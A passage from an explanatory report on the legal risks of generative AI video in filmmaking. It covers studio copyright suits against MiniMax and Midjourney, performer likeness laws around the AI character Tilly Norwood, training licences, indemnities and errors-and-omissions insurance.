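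But a Betamax recorder could copy only what its owner fed into it. Suppose a subscriber asks for "a tall villain in black armour with a red energy sword" and gets Darth Vader. The service, not the subscriber, supplied the shape of the helmet and the panel on the chest, so it is reasonable to say that the service made the copy. If the subscriber instead uploads a film still and asks the model to animate it, the service acts much more like a photocopier. The direct claim is therefore strongest for short text prompts and weakest for reference inputs, which professional users rely on most.

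### The case against MiniMax

The studios' suit against MiniMax concerns Hailuo AI, a service that makes images and short videos from prompts. MiniMax advertised it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The defendants include MiniMax, which is based in Shanghai, and Nanonoble, a Singapore company that provides the service. As in the Midjourney suit, the claims cover training, output and secondary liability. The studios are seeking up to $150,000 for each work infringed, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026).

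By December 2025 the studios had not formally delivered the complaint to any defendant, and Judge Stanley Blumenfeld asked them why he should not dismiss the case. They replied that the usual 90-day deadline does not apply to companies abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

In April 2026 the defendants asked Blumenfeld to dismiss the case. MiniMax said a US court had no authority over it. Nanonoble argued that a registered copyright in a film does not cover each character in it, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026). Nanonoble also relied on *Cox* and argued that US law does not reach training done abroad, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026). It challenged the studios' evidence too,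 arguing that they had generated the 52 sample videos themselves and that a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright.

Blumenfeld rejected all of these arguments on 22 May. The judge wrote that the studios "plausibly allege" direct and secondary infringement that was widespread and intentional, as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). The defendants' application to register the name MINIMAX as a US trademark was enough to keep them in a US court at this early stage, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). Distinctive characters can have their own copyright protection, and the judge accepted the 52 videos as evidence that Hailuo readily produces them.

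The ruling is also an early example of a claim that survives *Cox*. MiniMax had advertised Hailuo with AI-made pictures and videos of the studios' superheroes and paid Instagram users to do the same. Blumenfeld considered that enough to allege inducement. Kronstadt sits in the same court and may find the reasoning useful, but the studios would still have to show that Midjourney's marketing went as far as MiniMax's.

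This only allows the case to go ahead. The studios must still prove what MiniMax copied and where. As with ByteDance, a claim over training done entirely in China could fail even if the claim over clips delivered to Americans succeeds.

Nanonoble answered the complaint on 5 June and filed counterclaims. Hailuo's terms forbid infringing prompts and require users to "defend, indemnify, and hold harmless" the company against claims arising from their use. The studios' investigators had accepted those terms to make the sample videos, so Nanonoble says the studios must pay its costs and any damages. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI’s Terms of Use in Disney’s Answer* (2026) points out that the studios could then win the case and still end up owing money. The studios replied later that month that the terms are unenforceable in this case.

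A judge will probably be reluctant to let a company's terms of use protect it from claims by people whose work it copied. A judge seems much more likely to enforce the same clause against an effects artist who generated Spider-Man for a paying client. In August, Williams reported no further developments in the case. Law-firm and press accounts mention neither a trial date nor a separate answer from MiniMax.

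### What a court could award

Statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, not the number of clips. If the studios proved that a video service infringed 50 registered films, the award at the rates given earlier would be between $37,500 and $1.5 million, or up to $7.5 million (50 times $150,000) if the infringement was wilful.

These limits are the same whether users generated a hundred clips or a hundred million, although a judge or jury can consider the scale when choosing a figure between them. The studios' letters matter here even after *Cox*, because a company that keeps copying after a detailed complaint finds it harder to argue that it acted innocently.

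According to the studios, Midjourney made $300 million in 2024. An award of $7.5 million would be 2.5 percent of that, and the studios would need to prove wilful infringement of 2,000 works to be awarded the full $300 million. The training claim could therefore be more expensive than the claim over outputs, since a dataset may contain far more films than a lawyer can find by typing prompts. Anthropic's settlement was large because it covered roughly half a million books, at about $3,000 each.

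The studios could instead ask for their actual losses and the profits from the infringement, which might be worth more against a company with many subscribers. They could also ask the court to order the company to stop infringing. For a service that depends on one model, an order to withdraw that model would probably do more harm than the damages in this example.

### What the release of H3's weights changes

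A court order to stop works only if the company still controls the model. MiniMax has let anyone download H3, so people would keep generating video with it on their own machines even if the company closed Hailuo. The studios sued before MiniMax released H3 and would probably have to add new claims to cover the model's weights.

The release of H3 makes it hard to prove MiniMax vicariously liable for clips made by people who run the model privately, because MiniMax can't supervise them and earns no subscription from them. After *Cox*, contributory liability is also hard to prove, unless MiniMax promoted H3 as a way to make other companies' characters. In a case against the chip maker NVIDIA, which had distributed scripts that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books, the judge let contributory claims proceed because the scripts allegedly had no purpose except to speed up infringement,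 according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). H3 differs from the scripts described in those claims because it has many other purposes.

If a court finds that the weights of MiniMax's model contain protected parts of the studios' films, MiniMax has been distributing copies to the public, which is direct infringement. The first ruling on whether a model's weights contain protected work may come from the artists' case against Stability AI, which released the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion. According to The Verge Today's *Stability midjourney artist lawsuit copyright trademark claims approved*, Judge William Orrick allowed a claim that Stability had induced infringement to proceed in 2024, along with copyright claims against Runway, which helped to create the model, and DeviantArt, which used a version of it. The artists still have to prove those claims.

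The liability of sites that host the weights depends on the same question. If the weights contain no protected expression, a studio could at most claim that the host helps others to infringe, and *Cox* makes that claim hard to win. If the weights do contain protected expression, storing and distributing the file could infringe directly, even if the host did not know what was in it. US law protects hosts from damages over files that their users upload, provided the hosts meet several conditions and remove the material after a proper complaint, so a site would probably take H3 down once a studio made a credible demand. A site that also runs H3 for paying customers would be in much the same position as Midjourney.

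When a producer runs H3 locally, no outside service shares the blame. If a studio's character appears in a shot, the production company or its effects supplier clearly made the copy and may also have copied the weights. A studio that wants damages will find a production company in Los Angeles easier to sue than MiniMax.

Hiring an effects company does not remove that risk. Disney's supplier Digital Domain 3.0 used MOVA, Rearden's system for capturing actors' facial movements, on *Beauty and the Beast* without Rearden's permission, and Rearden sued Disney. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Cautionary Note for Studios in the AI Age* reads the appeal court's decision as a warning that studios may have to guard against infringement they could have controlled. In a later suit over two *Avengers* films, a judge dismissed Rearden's claim of contributory infringement but let its vicarious infringement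 claim against Disney proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2025). If a court rules that H3's weights are an infringing copy, a producer whose supplier used them could face the same claim, even if no copied character appears in the film.

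## Tilly Norwood and the laws on performers' likenesses

The studios' lawsuits concern films and characters, and do little to help an actor whose face appears in a generated clip. The best-known dispute about performers' likenesses is over Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated young woman whom the London production company Particle6 presents as an actress.

Particle6's founder, Eline van der Velden, a Dutch former actor, introduced the character in September 2025 at the Zurich Summit, a film-industry conference. The uproar began after reports that talent agents were interested in signing it, according to Smith's *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle 'AI actor' Tilly Norwood* (2025). Van der Velden was the source of the claim about the agents' interest, and two large agencies, Gersh and WME, soon said they would not represent the character.

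The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, responded on 30 September that Tilly Norwood "is not an actor" but a character made by a program trained, without permission or payment, on "the work of countless professional performers". It also reminded producers who have signed its contracts that they must notify the union and bargain before using such a character, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of 'AI Actors' Like Tilly Norwood*. Van der Velden called the character "a creative work" and compared AI to animation and puppetry, in a statement quoted by The Laconia Daily Sun.

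Most of the character's work since then has come from Particle6 itself. The company, which had already put it in a comedy sketch, released a music video in March 2026, but nobody had cast the character in a film by July, according to CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026). On 6 July, Particle6 announced that it was developing a feature, *Misaligned*, with the character in the lead, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. Particle6 had once claimed that the character could cut production costs by 90 percent. The film will use AI throughout but also human writers, technicians and actors, and Van der Velden now says such work needs "substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time", according to Prothom Alo's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film*.

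Tilly Norwood's publicity tour included a September interview with Piers Morgan. The software behind the character answered slowly and vaguely, then switched to Cantonese in the middle of a reply, according to McKay's *AI-Generated 'Actress' Tilly Norwood Starts Rambling in Cantonese During Piers Morgan Interview* (2026).

None of this suggests that Tilly Norwood has taken a film role from anyone. AI performers are a more immediate threat to actors' income in advertising. In *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood*, Van der Velden told FEED Magazine that Particle6 is "creating brand ambassadors for lots of clients". Lawmakers in New York and California have also concentrated on advertisements.

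### Replicas, lookalikes and composite faces

A generated face can copy a named actor, happen to resemble one, or blend so many faces that none is recognisable. Actors tend to object to all three for the same reasons, but the law protects actors mainly when people can recognise them.

A copy of a named actor is a digital replica, and the central question is whether the actor consented. Sora's clips of Bryan Cranston and the Seedance fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt both used digital replicas. A synthetic performer "must be wholly synthetic and not based on an actual performer", according to SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024). The union treats a character created to resemble an actor as a replica, even if the character has another name. It also does not count a character as synthetic if a live performer supplies the voice. The human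 actors working on *Misaligned* could therefore affect which rules apply to its star.

Likeness laws are hardest to apply when a character only resembles a performer, and Tilly Norwood has prompted one such claim. Briony Monroe, a 28-year-old Scottish performer, believes the character was modelled on her, and points to a medieval-themed picture on its Instagram page. Particle6 told STV News, in *'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'*, that it had not used Monroe's likeness, image, voice or personal data "in any way". The Laconia Daily Sun reported that other people saw a resemblance to Florence Pugh, which makes it harder to argue that the character is recognisably Monroe.

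Particle6's denial and the union's complaint could both be true. The company made its first sketch with ten AI tools, which other companies may have trained on footage of Monroe and thousands of other performers, even if nobody at Particle6 chose a picture of her. In the Morgan interview, the chatbot described the cast of *Misaligned* as "digital twins, just like me". That phrase usually means replicas of real people, but a chatbot's answer is poor evidence of how the characters' faces were designed.

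Data-protection law might provide better evidence. The British performers' union Equity plans to have tens of thousands of actors ask companies what personal data they hold about them, according to Digital Watch's *UK actors' union demands rights as AI uses performers' likenesses without consent*. A company's reply could reveal a folder of reference photographs, but it is less likely to reveal what an outside developer used to train its model years earlier.

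When a face draws on many performers and resembles none of them, likeness law gives nobody a clear claim. The union's contract goes further in one situation, requiring a producer to get an actor's consent if the producer types the actor's name and a facial feature into a prompt and the feature comes out recognisable. A producer who asks for one star's eyes and another's mouth might need permission from both, even if no viewer would mistake the result for either.

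### California's rules on contracts

California's Labor Code limits what a producer can do with a vague replica clause. According to the text in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, a clause is unenforceable for new performances recorded since 1 January 2025 if it meets all of these conditions:

- it allows a replica to do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person;
- it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and those uses go beyond what the contract and the original performance would suggest;
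- the performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose agreement expressly covers replicas.

If an extra with no lawyer or union signs a contract that lets the producer use a body scan "for any purpose", the producer cannot rely on that clause to put the scan in a new film. The same clause would pass this test if a union agreement covered replicas. The section makes a clause unenforceable but does not set damages, so a performer who wanted money would need another claim.

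The dispute between the Scottish voice artist Gayanne Potter and the company ReadSpeaker shows why a contract's wording matters. Potter understood that the recordings made for ReadSpeaker were for accessibility, but later came to believe they were used in Iona, a general-purpose AI voice. ReadSpeaker says it has a contract and has addressed Potter's concerns, according to STV News. California's rule would not apply in Scotland, but with a specific list of uses, both sides would have known what they were agreeing to.

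### Dead performers and the AI version of Val Kilmer

California protects dead performers in films more explicitly than living ones. Its law on dead performers originally covered merchandise and advertising, as Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead* explains, and a later amendment added films and recordings. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" an unauthorised digital replica in such a work owes at least $10,000, or the actual damages if those are higher. A streaming service can therefore be liable as well as a producer, and the provision does not require proof that either knew consent was missing.

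Producers need consent from people who together hold more than half of the rights, whether they inherited or bought them. If an unmarried star dies without a will and leaves two children, each holds half, so both have to agree. If there are three children, any two can consent without the third. Heirs can recover damages only for uses that happen after they register their claim with the state, and producers can check the public list of claims. The rights end 70 years after death. Humphrey Bogart died in January 1957, so after January 2027 this law will no longer require consent for a replica of him.

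A replica needs no consent if it appears in news, sports coverage, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, or if its appearance is fleeting. Documentaries and biographical works can also show dead people as themselves, even if partly fictional, unless the work falsely suggests that they took part. This exception does not cover casting a dead actor as someone else.

*As Deep as the Grave* is a film of that last kind. Its makers announced in March 2026 that an AI version of Val Kilmer would play a priest. Kilmer had taken the part years before his death in 2025 but was too ill to film it. His estate and his daughter supported the replica, and the producers said they had paid the estate and followed the union's guidelines. Accepting the role did not mean agreeing to a digital performance, so the estate's permission was still important.

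### Living performers and advertisements

Section 3344 of California's Civil Code applies to anyone who knowingly uses a living person's name, voice or likeness without consent to advertise or sell something, according to Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute*. A 2025 amendment, SB 683, lets performers ask for a court order, and some orders require the other side to remove the material within two business days.

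SB 683 may also have added digital replicas to the section, but this is less certain. Hunton and *A quick look at California's recent Right of Publicity amendment* (2025) both say it did. But an analysis by the California Assembly lists the replica wording as part of another bill, SB 11, and the official summary of SB 683 on CalMatters says that changes taken from SB 11 take effect only if both bills become law.

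*A quick look* argues that the wording was unnecessary anyway, because "likeness" already covers a realistic computer image. It cites cases that the singers Bette Midler and Tom Waits won over commercials that used soundalikes. They relied on California's common law, which judges have developed alongside the statute. Those cases help an actor whose face an AI model has imitated, since they show that an advertiser can be liable without copying a recording.

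An AI-generated performer who resembles no real person gives nobody a reason to sue, so states have turned to requiring disclosure. On 16 September 2026, California adopted SB 1050, which requires advertisements to disclose AI-generated performers clearly, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026). The law applies to advertisements shown in California and had SAG-AFTRA's support, as Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* reported.

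New York's version took effect in June 2026. Anyone who produces or creates an advertisement must disclose a synthetic performer if they know it contains one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 after that, which is small for a large advertiser. The law exempts publishers and broadcasters that only carry the advertisement, audio-only advertisements, and AI used only to translate a human performer's words. Trailers and posters for films and games are also exempt if the character appears in the same way in the work itself. Particle6 could therefore advertise *Misaligned* in New York without a label, but a shampoo company that used the same character in its advertisements would need one. News and parody fall outside the law unless they are part of an advertisement.

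### The federal bill, Denmark and the European Union

Senators reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025 to create a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance, whether the person is living or dead. Congress had apparently not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January. It would require consent from the person or their heirs. People who knowingly publish unauthorised replicas would be liable, as would companies whose products are designed mainly to make them. Online platforms could avoid liability by removing replicas after a complaint. The exemptions include news, documentary and biographical uses, criticism, satire and parody. A general video model would probably not count as a product designed mainly for unauthorised replicas, so the bill would put more pressure on users and platforms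 than on developers.

Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025, as an amendment to its copyright law. It would cover ordinary people as well as performers, and require consent before anyone publishes a realistic digital imitation of them. Protection would last until 50 years after death. Satire, parody and caricature would generally be exempt, and platforms would have to act on complaints under existing EU rules. The government aimed for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026. These are the proposed terms, so a producer would need to check what parliament adopted.

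The EU's AI Act covers labelling and leaves consent to other laws. Since 2 August 2026, a business that uses AI to make a deepfake has had to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Parody and other artistic, satirical or fictional works still need a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that does not spoil the work, perhaps in the credits. News video has no general exemption, but people making clips for purely private purposes do not have to label them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

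Developers have a separate duty to make generated files detectable by software. EU negotiators agreed in May to give developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

### One clip in several countries

Suppose a company in London generates a scene with a detective who looks very much like a living Hollywood star. Nobody typed the star's name or uploaded a photograph, and the credits call the detective an AI actor. An American streaming service shows the scene in California, New York and Denmark. The company later uses the same face in a car advertisement.

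| Law | Scene in a drama | Car advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No general right over one's image | Possible claim if viewers think the star endorsed the car |
| California | Weak claim under section 3344; a common-law claim is possible | Strong claim if the advertiser knew of the resemblance |
| New York's disclosure law | Does not apply | Label required only if viewers cannot identify a real performer |
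| NO FAKES Act, if enacted | Consent required if the star is readily identifiable | Same |
| Denmark, as proposed | Consent required if the face is a realistic imitation of the star | Same |
| EU AI Act | A discreet disclosure, if the scene counts as a deepfake | A clear disclosure, if it counts as a deepfake |

New York's law defines a synthetic performer as one whom viewers cannot recognise as a real performer. If the resemblance to a star is close enough, the advertiser therefore has no duty to label it, but the star can sue under the state's older law on commercial use of a person's image. This makes sense because the advertiser can't claim a resemblance to avoid the label and then deny it in the lawsuit.

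Section 3344 requires a knowing use, so the company has a good defence if it did not notice the resemblance. That defence weakens once the star's lawyer writes to complain, and an email asking the effects artist for "someone like" the star would badly damage it. The company has good reason to keep its prompts and reference images, which may show how it arrived at the face. The label "AI actor" does not help much, because viewers learn how the company made the face but the company still lacks the star's consent.

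The star would probably pursue the streaming service first if it has offices in California and can remove the scene quickly. The service could then try to recover its costs from the London company under their contract. The model's developer is a less likely target unless it promoted the model for imitating stars. If the star had died, the California claim over the drama would be much stronger, because the $10,000 rule covers films and does not require the defendant to have acted knowingly.

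### The free-speech objection

Film-makers have long portrayed real people without permission in biographical dramas, satires and documentaries. A broad right over likenesses could let celebrities and their heirs block unflattering portrayals, and could lead small producers to drop lawful ones they can't afford to defend. CCIA's *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024) addressed the bill that created California's rule on digital replicas of dead people. It asked lawmakers to limit liability to uses that cause harm and to distinguish between an AI system's developer, the company that deploys it and the person who uses it.

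SB 683's two-day deadline is another worry. It can follow an order that a judge grants without notifying the other side, so a film-maker might have to withdraw a satire before arguing that it is satire. The First Amendment Coalition and the Motion Picture Association both opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly. Advertisers also objected to SB 1050, which they said "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). That complaint is less persuasive, because an advertiser can add the label and still say everything else it wanted to.

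Performers can reply that an actress who plays a famous singer gives her own performance, while a realistic replica of the singer can replace work that the singer would have been paid to do. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar distinction in 1977, when it ruled that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that had broadcast a human cannonball's entire act without his consent. Most replica laws also exempt parody, criticism and biography. An earlier draft of California's rule on replicas of dead people applied those exemptions only as far as the First Amendment protected the use, according to the California Senate. The final text drops that condition, so a parodist can rely on the exemption without first showing that the First Amendment protects the parody.

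The reply is convincing for close replicas of named actors, especially in new roles, but much weaker for lookalikes. Many people share a jaw or a hairstyle, and a right that covered every resemblance would let famous actors control the faces of unknown actors who look like them. If Monroe could stop Particle6 from using Tilly Norwood's face because of one picture, Pugh might be able to do the same because of another.

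## Licensed models, indemnities and insurance

Copyright and likeness law determine whom a studio or performer can sue over a generated shot. Contracts then shift the cost between companies. A developer can license the films it trains on or promise to pay its customers' legal costs, and a producer can buy insurance. These arrangements cover different claims, and a producer who has all of them can still have to pay part of the cost.

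### Google's talks with the studios

Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025, according to Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025). By September 2026, Google was reportedly negotiating with several of the largest studios for permission to train its models on their films and series, according to gen-ai.news' *Google needs Hollywood more than the studios need AI* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge. The letter may have made Google keener to pay, but Google was already interested in such deals. Bloomberg's *Alphabet, Meta offer millions to partner with Hollywood on AI* (2024) described similar approaches in May 2024, when no studio had yet agreed to a major AI deal with the largest technology companies.

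Google could be buying two kinds of licence. A training licence would let it copy films to build a model, while an output licence would let users generate a studio's characters, as Disney's planned agreement with OpenAI would have done. Google could pay a studio such as Disney about $40 million for an output licence to generate content from a single character, according to Los Angeles Times reporting cited in MediaPost's *Google's AI Needs*.

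At $40 million per character, 25 characters would cost $1 billion, and the 200 in Disney's agreement with OpenAI would cost $8 billion. Disney would presumably accept much less for minor characters. Still, the fee for one character at $40 million would cover about two fifths of a typical wide-release film, which MediaPost says now costs nearly $100 million to produce. The meetings with Google were introductory, so the $40 million is far from an agreed price.

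An unnamed AI expert says in TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* that Google trained Veo 3 on YouTube's entire 20-year archive, and that Google considers the data clean because of YouTube's agreement with its users. But a user who uploads a scene from a Pixar film does not own it and cannot give Google permission to use it. A licence from Disney would solve that problem for Disney's films, and Google could then offer the model to producers who avoid models with doubtful training data.

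A licence for future training does not excuse past copying unless the studio also agrees to drop its old claims. Google would probably insist on that, and a studio should charge for it separately. The contract also has to specify what happens when the licence ends. Google can delete its copies of the films, but it has no simple way to remove what a model learned from them.

gen-ai.news warns that accepting Google's money could weaken the studios' legal and bargaining positions. The warning about bargaining is reasonable, because the first agreement would set a price that later buyers could quote. The legal warning is less convincing, because a signed training licence would be evidence of the market that the studios say unlicensed training harms. A very cheap licence would be a mistake, though, since a developer such as Midjourney could cite it as proof that the loss was small.

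Studios believe they can license a film they own, but an actor would want a say if the model learns the actor's face or voice from it, Bloomberg reported. A studio could promise Google that it holds every necessary right, and would then have to pay if an actor proved otherwise. Or it could license only the film's copyright and leave Google to deal with the actors.

In June 2026, Google also invested $75 million in A24 and formed a research partnership with the studio to develop tools and techniques for film-makers (Knapp, 2026, *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership*). Owning shares in a film company does not give an investor permission to copy its films, so Google would still need a licence to train on A24's catalogue.

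### What became of Lionsgate's deal with Runway

In September 2024, two years before Google's talks became public, the AI video company Runway announced a licensing deal to train a model on Lionsgate's film catalogue, including the *Twilight*, *John Wick* and *Hunger Games* series, for the studio's own film-makers to use. Meyer (2024), in *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal*, called the agreement groundbreaking.

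Only Lionsgate would have access to this model, so other Runway customers could not use it to generate John Wick. But a year later, people familiar with the project told TheWrap that Lionsgate's catalogue was too small for what the studio wanted to do. One said even Disney's would be too small.

Lionsgate has more than 20,000 titles, which would run for about 30,000 hours if they averaged 90 minutes each. YouTube has long said that people upload more than 500 hours of video to it every minute, so it receives that much in an hour. A general video model needs examples of almost everything that might appear in a shot, but a film library with plenty of gunfights may have few examples of a particular animal or machine.

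Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, told New York magazine's Vulture that he could have AI turn one of the studio's action franchises into an anime suitable for younger viewers. "Three hours later, I'll have the movie," he said. The model trained on Lionsgate's catalogue was far from capable of this.

The planned model was a variant of Runway's main model, which Runway had already trained on other material. Lionsgate's permission covered only the 20,000 titles that Runway added. If Runway had infringed copyright when it built the main model, adding licensed titles would not have undone the infringement.

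Lionsgate also had to consider whether actors, writers and directors held rights in parts of its films. Ray Seilie, a lawyer, told TheWrap that studio lawyers were probably being cautious and "seeking permission rather than forgiveness".

In June 2026, the companies announced that Lionsgate had taken a stake in Runway and that they would develop new projects together, starting with short AI-generated episodes based on existing Lionsgate properties. They did not name the properties (Chitwood, 2026, *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*). In its announcement, Runway (2026) described the original partnership as the use of its tools for planning shots, storyboarding and making finished frames, and did not mention the custom model. Lionsgate seems to have moved from training its own model to using Runway's ordinary products and sharing in the results.

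Runway is a defendant in the artists' lawsuit over Stable Diffusion, and a large award against it would reduce the value of Lionsgate's stake in Runway. Shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's damages, so Lionsgate could lose its investment but probably no more.

The partnership is not exclusive. The streaming service Lionsgate Play is using Google Cloud technology to make a series with an AI-generated lead actor, according to Фильм Про's *Lionsgate Play взяла ИИ-актёра на главную роль в сериале*.

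### Models trained on licensed footage

Moonvalley, a Toronto startup, tried to build a general model without scraping. In March 2025 it announced Marey, a video model that it said relied "exclusively on ethically sourced data owned and licensed by the company". Its chief executive, Naeem Talukdar, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the industry had assumed this could not be done, and that this assumption was where "the fair use arguments kind of came from".

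Licensed data is less varied, but Talukdar believed Marey was at least as good as its rivals. If so, that would also help the studios in court by weakening a rival's claim that it needed to copy whole films. But Talukdar was selling the model, and a claim of equal quality in early 2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

When Moonvalley released Marey more widely in July 2025, the model made 1080p clips of up to five seconds, far shorter than the leading models can make now. Users could control the camera, transfer a pose or replace part of a picture. PetaPixel's *Moonvalley Releases Marey, an ‘Ethical’ AI Video Tool Built for Pro Filmmakers* (2025) pointed out that people who supplied licensed footage may have signed their contracts long before generative AI existed. A stock-footage licence that allows "any use" might cover training, but one that allows use "in audiovisual productions"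 might not, which would leave the company that bought the footage without the right to train on it.

Adobe trained its first Firefly image model on its stock library, openly licensed material and works whose copyright had expired. In 2024 it acknowledged that about 5 percent of the training images had come from other AI generators, because contributors had been selling such images through the library. Adobe could have a valid contract with every contributor and still not know what those generators had copied.

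In June 2026, Moonvalley merged into Reka, a San Francisco AI company. Digital Today, citing The Information, reported that Reka paid entirely in shares. Moonvalley had raised $154 million. The combined team will work on models that help robots and other machines act in the physical world. Reka (2026) did not mention Marey in its announcement.

This is a problem for anyone who chose Marey for its legal safety. A film can earn money for decades, and a claim over one of its shots may arrive years after the supplier has changed its business or closed. The producer then needs the supplier's records to show where the training data came from, and the supplier needs enough money to honour any promises it made.

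Licensing the training data also doesn't cover material that a user uploads. If an artist uploads a still of Darth Vader to a model trained only on licensed footage and asks it to make the figure walk, the result copies Darth Vader. The training licenses put the developer in a much better legal position than Midjourney, but they don't improve the artist's position.

### What an indemnity covers

Adobe announced an indemnity for business customers of Firefly in June 2023, and Google Cloud announced its own that October. Google's indemnity covered claims that Google had infringed somebody's rights by training on their material. It also covered claims over what customers generated, as long as the customers had not deliberately tried to infringe.

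A producer who uses an online service seldom needs the promise about training, because a studio with a complaint about training will normally sue the developer, which made the copies. The promise about output matters more, because a producer is much more likely to face a claim over a finished shot.

This second promise is also easier to lose. An artist who types "Darth Vader" has given the AI company written evidence that the copying was deliberate. The same goes for an artist who turns off a filter or rewords a refused prompt until it works. These indemnities also commonly exclude material the customer uploaded, changes the customer made afterwards, and use that continues after a complaint. If an artist repaints a generated villain's helmet and the claim is that the repainted helmet looks like Darth Vader's, the AI company can reasonably say that its model did not cause the claim.

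Professional work therefore gets the least protection. An indemnity, like a studio's direct claim against a service, is strongest for short text prompts and weakest for uploaded references. A visual-effects artist who uploads six reference images to keep a costume consistent may lack two protections that a user who types a vague description may have: a good argument that the service made the copy, and a promise from the service to pay.

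Some services instead ask users to indemnify them, as MiniMax does in Hailuo's terms. An effects company that signs such terms gets no protection from the service and may have to pay the service's lawyers as well as its own.

Producers can also easily use a model that the indemnity does not cover, because some AI companies offer other companies' models alongside their own. In summer 2026, Runway advertised unlimited use of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 on its website. Adobe's Firefly gives users access to models from Google, OpenAI and Luma AI, according to TheWrap. Adobe based its original indemnity on how it had trained its own models, so the indemnity may not cover shots made in Firefly with another company's model.

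Software contracts often limit a supplier's total liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous year, and only some exempt indemnities from that limit. Suppose an effects company paid $12,000 for a video service in that year and faces a claim that costs $1.5 million. If the limit applies, the service owes at most $12,000. A large studio can negotiate a higher limit, but a small effects company usually has to accept the standard terms. AI companies also change those terms, so a careful producer keeps a copy of the version in force when the artist made the shot.

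### Insurance and clearance

Errors-and-omissions insurance covers a film's producer and distributor against claims such as copyright infringement, defamation and invasion of privacy. Distributors usually require it before release. Policies often cover up to $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, after the producer has paid a deductible.

To get a policy, the producer has to clear the film. A lawyer or researcher goes through the script and the finished cut and lists the names, faces, songs, clips and artworks in them. For each one, the producer needs a licence, a signed release or a legal opinion that no permission is needed. The producer also has to show an unbroken series of contracts linking the original writer to the production company.

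Generated footage is hard to clear because clearance normally starts from a known source. If a painting hangs on the wall of a set, someone can find out who painted it. An AI-generated painting has no painter to trace, but it may still closely resemble an existing work. A researcher can check a shot for well-known characters, famous faces and logos, and a reverse image search may find other resemblances, but nobody can compare the shot with everything in an undisclosed training set.

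A producer can at least document how the shot was made. An insurer deciding whether to cover it will want to know which model and account the artist used, what the prompts said, where the reference images came from, whether any performer agreed to a replica, and who compared the result with existing characters. An artist can record this in a few minutes while making the shot, but may be unable to reconstruct it two years later.

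The "don't ask, don't tell" approach that Joel Kuwahara described can put a film's insurance at risk. If an artist doesn't disclose using AI-generated footage, and the producer tells the insurer that the film contains none, the answer on the application is wrong. Depending on the policy and the state's law, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim or cancel the cover, including for parts of the film that have nothing to do with AI.

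Some insurers would prefer not to cover AI at all. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard generative-AI exclusions to general liability policies, using wording drafted by the insurance data company Verisk. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions cover for businesses. Film policies have their own wording, so neither exclusion automatically applies to a production. Still, a producer should read a policy's exclusions before assuming that the cover bought for the last film will suit the next one, especially since a distributor may check only that a policy exists.

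Clearance is also the last cheap chance to catch a problem. Midjourney says it cannot actively police its tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to notify it, according to Bloomberg Government. A notice may come soon enough to take a picture off a website, but a producer gets it when the series is already streaming. Replacing a shot that would have cost a few hundred dollars to regenerate before release may then mean redelivering the whole episode in every country.

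### Following one claim

Suppose a streaming service releases a series with an eight-second shot of a villain who looks much like a character from another studio's films. An artist at an effects company made the shot with an online AI service, and nobody noticed the resemblance. The studio sues the streaming service, which cannot defend itself by saying it did not know.

The case settles for $600,000 after $900,000 in legal costs, and replacing the shot costs another $100,000, for a total of $1.6 million. In its contract with the streaming service, the producer promised that the series infringes nobody's rights and agreed to pay if it does, so the service sends the producer the bill.

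The producer has an errors-and-omissions policy with a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit that includes legal costs. The policy does not cover replacing the shot. The insurer pays $1 million towards the settlement and legal costs. The producer pays the $25,000 deductible, the $475,000 above the limit and the $100,000 for the new shot, a total of $600,000.

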